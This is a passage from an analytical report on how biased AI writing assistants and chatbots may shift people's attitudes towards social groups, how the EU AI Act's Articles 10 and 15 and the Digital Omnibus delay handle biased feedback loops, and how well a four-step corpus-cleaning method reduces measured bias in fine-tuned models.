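*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues, some of them with an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. In a survey afterward, participants who had used a biased assistant expressed attitudes closer to its position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Opinions about policies may be easier to shift than feelings about a religious or ethnic group.

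It is less clear whether prejudice enters the text that people write with a model. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), which examines gender bias in student essays, notes that controlled studies are few and earlier results were mixed.

Telling readers that a model wrote something may make little difference. Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, showed Spanish speakers 20 stereotyped statements from Google's autocomplete, such as "Men suppress their feelings", and 20 accurate statements about gender written by people. In one version, participants learned that AI had generated some of the statements, but not which ones. Most of the 122 participants completed two questionnaires five days apart.

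The notice had no overall effect on agreement. The median rating for the stereotyped statements was 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, with or without the notice. Participants agreed more with the accurate statements even when they didn't know where the statements came from.

Serrano and colleagues suggest that people may examine AI-generated content less critically, but the unchanged ratings don't show that, because the vague notice gave participants no reason to doubt any particular statement. Glickman and Sharot, by contrast, told participants that one partner was an AI trained for the task, which made them change their answers more often. The Spanish experiment also compared ratings only with and without a notice, so it can't show whether reading stereotypes makes people believe them.

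### Does the change last?

People can keep making an AI system's errors after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants classified images of coloured cells to diagnose a fictitious disease, with help from an AI that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. They kept making that mistake after the help ended. The task did not involve prejudice.

The closest evidence on attitudes towards a group over time comes from an attempt to reduce hostility. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,358 people in Britain and Kenya. Some participants talked to a chatbot that asked them to imagine being refugees, for example while leaving home or reaching a border. A control group talked to the chatbot about cats and dogs.

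The role-play raised support for helping refugees by 9.7 points more than the control conversation did in the first British experiment, and by 12.6 points more in Kenya. But participants' general perceptions of refugees, such as how warm and trustworthy they seemed, did not change significantly in any experiment.

The third experiment followed 521 people in Britain for two weeks. Right after the conversation, support for helping refugees was 7.7 points higher in the role-play group than in the control group. Two weeks later, the difference was 5.9 points and no longer statistically significant. The uncertainty ranged from almost no effect to about 12 points, so the result doesn't show the effect had disappeared. Bashardoust and colleagues estimate that they would need about 200 people in each group to test this properly.

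One conversation could therefore change what people were willing to support more easily than it could change how they saw the group. If prejudice works the same way, a biased chatbot might affect someone's next decision without changing an established stereotype. However, this chatbot was trying to make people more supportive, and we can infer little from a few minutes with it about the effect of years of exposure to small biases in the other direction.

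Whether unchecked use reinforces prejudice over time depends heavily on how much of each shift lasts until the next use. Suppose a week of using a biased assistant moves someone's judgement by 2 points. If half of the accumulated shift fades before the following week, the total levels off at 4 points, but if only a tenth fades, it approaches 20. None of these experiments measures how quickly a shift in prejudice against an ethnic or religious group fades.

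The claim also assumes that systems are consistently biased in the same direction, but many aren't. Törnberg's models, for example, favoured Arab names when judging who was hireable but penalised African American English. Reinforcement is more plausible for stereotypes that many models share, such as the link between Jewish characters and finance, because users would encounter them whichever assistant they chose. Lasting reinforcement is a reasonable concern, but current evidence doesn't establish it. A stronger test would give people biased or balanced assistants for several months, then measure their attitudes some weeks after they stopped using them.

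### What reduces the effect

An accurate system can improve people's judgement in the same way that a biased one distorts it. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with an algorithm that always gave the correct answer reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In a longer follow-up, the error fell by 3.6 points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points on average pushed their estimates up. In both cases, participants gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

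Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was the same. Asking users whether a system has affected them is therefore a poor way to check for bias.

Reducing the bias in the system itself looks like the most dependable remedy. In Wilson and colleagues' study, people chose evenly when the recommendations were balanced. For traits such as warmth or ambition, though, a developer must first choose a benchmark.

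Warnings about AI errors help to some extent. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, used a similar fictitious medical task in three experiments. Participants classified 60 tissue samples with a biased AI and then 25 without it. They copied the AI less and acquired less of its bias when told that it was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias also reduced the bias they acquired. Even so, people who received AI help made more errors than people who worked alone.

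Training people to recognise their own stereotypes has weaker support. In the hiring experiment, some participants took an Implicit Association Test on race and status before choosing candidates. The researchers report that this increased choices against the stereotype by 13%, but the comparisons between individual groups were not statistically significant, and participants' test scores did not predict their choices.

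Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer may keep them from copying that answer, but they can still learn the AI's bias. The participants who judged the sad and happy faces answered first every time, and their judgement still drifted.

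## The EU rule on biased output that feeds back

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has two articles that impose duties concerning feedback loops. Both apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants.

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It emphasizes cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Developers must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used.

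The European Commission's *Article 15* sets a rule in paragraph 4 for systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must deal with any feedback loops that remain.

If recruiters copy a hiring tool's biased recommendations and the tool updates itself every week on their shortlists, Article 15(4) covers the resulting feedback loop. If the developer instead trains a new version on the shortlists a year later, Article 15(4) probably doesn't apply, because the tool did not keep learning after it went on sale. Article 10 still applies, because the shortlists are now training data.

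Article 15 treats feedback loops as part of robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. A feedback loop can make a system more biased without disrupting its performance, as happened in one of Proskurina and colleagues' runs.

### Which systems the rules cover

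A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. INNOQ's *Annex III* summarises the eight areas listed as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit scoring, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission gives the example of a system that matches jobseekers with vacancies.

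The rules would therefore cover the hiring recommendations that Wilson and colleagues studied and a bank's use of a model to assess loan applications. They would not normally cover GPT-4's stories about Indian weddings, a chatbot's choice of news sources or Grokipedia's articles, because telling stories and answering general questions are not on the list.

Under *Regulation 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and Council of June 13, 2024*, most chatbots and text generators fall into a separate category with transparency duties. Their providers must mark generated text as artificial. Marking could help developers keep such text out of a training corpus if the marks survive copying, but it does not remove stereotypes from the text.

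Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6* stresses that a system's classification depends heavily on the purpose its provider states. A general chatbot is usually outside the high-risk rules, but a recruitment product built on the same model is covered by them. The recruitment company may have to answer for bias that came from a corpus it has never seen. The Act generally requires the original provider to help anyone who turns its system into a high-risk one, unless the provider has clearly ruled out such a change.

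### The delay

The high-risk duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before the first deadline. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
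| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers justified the delay mainly by saying that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were behind schedule, which would have made compliance much more expensive. A company that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply. Without standards, a developer would have to guess how much bias in a text corpus is acceptable and how to measure it.

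The argument against the delay is that people who apply for jobs or loans in the meantime go without the protection of these duties, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The delay also lets more systems qualify for an existing exemption. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, so developers of hiring tools now have 16 more months to release products that will be exempt. Later copies of the same model are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

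This exemption is a particular problem for systems with feedback loops. If learning from new data doesn't count as a significant change in design, a hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could keep learning from its own recommendations for years without having to comply with Article 15(4). Missing standards are a good reason to postpone a deadline, but they hardly justify leaving such a system exempt once the standards exist.

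### Using ethnicity and religion to find bias

To check whether a hiring tool rejects Muslims more often than other applicants, a company needs to know which applicants are Muslim. EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. The AI Act originally made an exception for providers who were checking high-risk systems for bias. The Omnibus extended this exception to providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) of all AI systems and models.

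The processing must still be "strictly necessary". The European Commission had proposed a looser test, but lawmakers restored the stricter one, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record its reasons, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

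Many tests in earlier sections could not have met this condition, because researchers found bias using invented names and CVs. A company needs real data to learn what happened to actual applicants, whose CVs contain clues that the invented ones lack. The deletion rule is poorly suited to tracking feedback loops, since a company has to measure the same groups repeatedly to see whether a bias is growing. The ban on sharing could also make outside audits harder.

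For systems outside the high-risk category, the company behind a chatbot or an AI-written encyclopedia may now use sensitive data to look for bias under the same conditions, but the exception does not require it to look.

### Cleaning a text corpus in four steps

Developers who are willing to act still need a method that works on text. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) built one with the AI Act in mind. Unlike the filters developers use when first building a corpus, the method rewrites sentences as well as removing them. They tested it on Small Heap, a collection of 50 million tokens from news, Wikipedia and other web pages.

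The first component lists words that refer to each group. GPT-4.1 proposed the words and a person checked them, removing "European" from the list for Christianity, for example, and "conservative" from the one for Judaism. The final lists had 142 words each for men and women, but only 18 for Buddhism.

The second component counts those words and calculates a representation score:

score = ½ × the sum over all groups of |group's share − equal share|

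A score of zero means that every group appears equally often. Male words made up 71.6% of the gendered words in Small Heap, so the score for gender was 0.216. The score for religion was 0.409, because 61% of the religious words referred to Christianity. Islam's share was 19.7%, almost exactly the 20% it would have if all five religions appeared equally often. Islam's share therefore added almost nothing to the score, which doesn't measure whether mentions of Muslims concern prayer or bombings.

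The third component looks for explicit stereotypes. One language model flags possible cases, and a larger one identifies features such as how broadly the sentence generalises. A formula turns these features into a score for the stereotype's strength, and the pipeline deletes sentences that score above a threshold. On 134 sentences from Small Heap, this method agreed with human judgements 79.9% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the first model alone. The component checks only sentences that contain a word from the lists, which exclude personal names, so it would miss a story in which "Ayman Elamin" commits a violent crime. This kind of indirect association remained in InstructGPT after tuning.

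The fourth component swaps words for an overrepresented group with words for an underrepresented one, for example "he" with "she". The simple version swaps words in about half of the eligible sentences. The careful version skips political and historical sentences, mostly uses a language model to choose the new word, and checks the result. In the table, a "correct" decision can include leaving a sentence unchanged.

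| | Gender | Age | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that mention a group | 509,658 | 54,971 | 21,912 |
| Deleted as strong stereotypes | 2.6% | 3.4% | 7.8% |
| Representation score before | 0.216 | 0.355 | 0.409 |
| Score after simple swaps | 0.121 | 0.054 | 0.217 |
| Score after careful swaps | 0.080 | 0.334 | 0.378 |
| Correct decisions, simple | 40% | 23% | 6% |
| Correct decisions, careful | 77% | 78% | 46% |

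The careful version worked well for gender. For religion, it barely changed the score and got more than half of its decisions wrong. The paper's text puts the careful version above 70% overall, but its own figure for religion contradicts this. The percentages are rough because one person judged 100 sentences for each. The careful version did better on gender because a sentence like "The engineer said she would review the code" works equally well with "he", whereas people usually mention religion because it matters to the sentence. For example, replacing "Muslims" with "Buddhists" in a sentence about Ramadan makes it false.

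### Did cleaner text produce fairer models?

Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B) on the cleaned text. They did this only for gender, so the experiment did not test whether cleaning reduces religious bias in a model. They also fine-tuned each model on a similar amount of uncleaned text, a comparison that many earlier studies had left out.

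The result depends on which models the ones trained on cleaned text are compared with. Four standard bias tests, three models and two versions of the cleaned text give 24 comparisons. The models trained on cleaned text scored better than the original models in 17 of these, including all 16 for the two Llama models, but better than the models trained on uncleaned text in only eight. Much of the apparent benefit of cleaning came from fine-tuning on ordinary text.

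The scores on CrowS-Pairs, where 50% is the ideal, show how small the differences were.

| Model | Original | Uncleaned text | Simple swaps | Careful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52.5% | 51.3% | 56.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.8% | 64.4% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.5% |

The paper gives no error bars. All the scores are multiples of 1/320, which suggests that the test used 320 sentence pairs. With 320 pairs, the uncertainty in each score would be about 5 points either way, which is at least as large as almost every difference in the table.

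A more specific test did show an effect. The models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a" for ten stereotypically female and ten stereotypically male occupations. These are the results for the largest model, converted from the paper's scores into the share of gendered words that refer to women.

| Occupations | Original | Uncleaned text | Simple swaps | Careful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
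| Stereotypically female | 71% | 60% | 85% | 74% |
| Stereotypically male | 21% | 20% | 64% | 47% |

Görge and colleagues describe this as less bias for the male occupations and overcorrection for the female ones. They blame the swaps, which only replaced male words with female ones. Cleaning pushed every occupation towards women, but it also weakened the stereotype. The gap between the two rows, which shows how strongly the model links gender to occupation, was 40 points after training on uncleaned text, 21 after the simple swaps and 27 after the careful ones. The gap also narrowed in the two smaller models, although in Qwen3 this was partly because cleaning brought women's share in the female occupations close to its 100% limit.

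The researchers suggest several reasons why this barely showed up in the standard tests. The fine-tuning text contained only 18.7 million tokens, which is tiny compared with the models' earlier training data. Deleting a stereotype from new text also doesn't remove it from a model that has already learned it. And bias tests often give conflicting results because they measure different things. Cleaning the whole training corpus might work better, but the researchers didn't test that.

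### What the gap means for a regulator

In its Article 10 documentation, a developer using this pipeline could report 13,452 deleted stereotypes and a 63% lower representation score for gender, then sell a model that does no better on standard bias tests than one trained on uncleaned text. Article 10 requires "appropriate" measures but doesn't state how much the finished system must improve. A regulator who relied on the representation score might even prefer the simple swaps for religion, which nearly halved the score by adding many errors to the corpus.

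Evidence about data therefore can't replace tests of the system's output. For a hiring tool, the most relevant test would be to give it identical CVs under different names, as researchers have done, rather than have it choose between stereotyped sentences. The regulator would also need results for the same model trained on uncleaned data, because a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the cleaning look responsible for improvements it didn't cause. The regulator should also choose the tests in advance. Otherwise, the developer of the largest model here could report only the near-equal result for male occupations.

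Article 15(4) is harder to enforce, because a system can pass every test on the day it goes on sale and become biased later. Taori and Hashimoto's analysis suggests that adding new human data can limit this drift. In hiring, however, a shortlist that a recruiter copied from the system would count as human data and still carry the system's bias. To get data that could correct the system, the developer would need some recruiters to choose candidates without seeing the system's recommendations.
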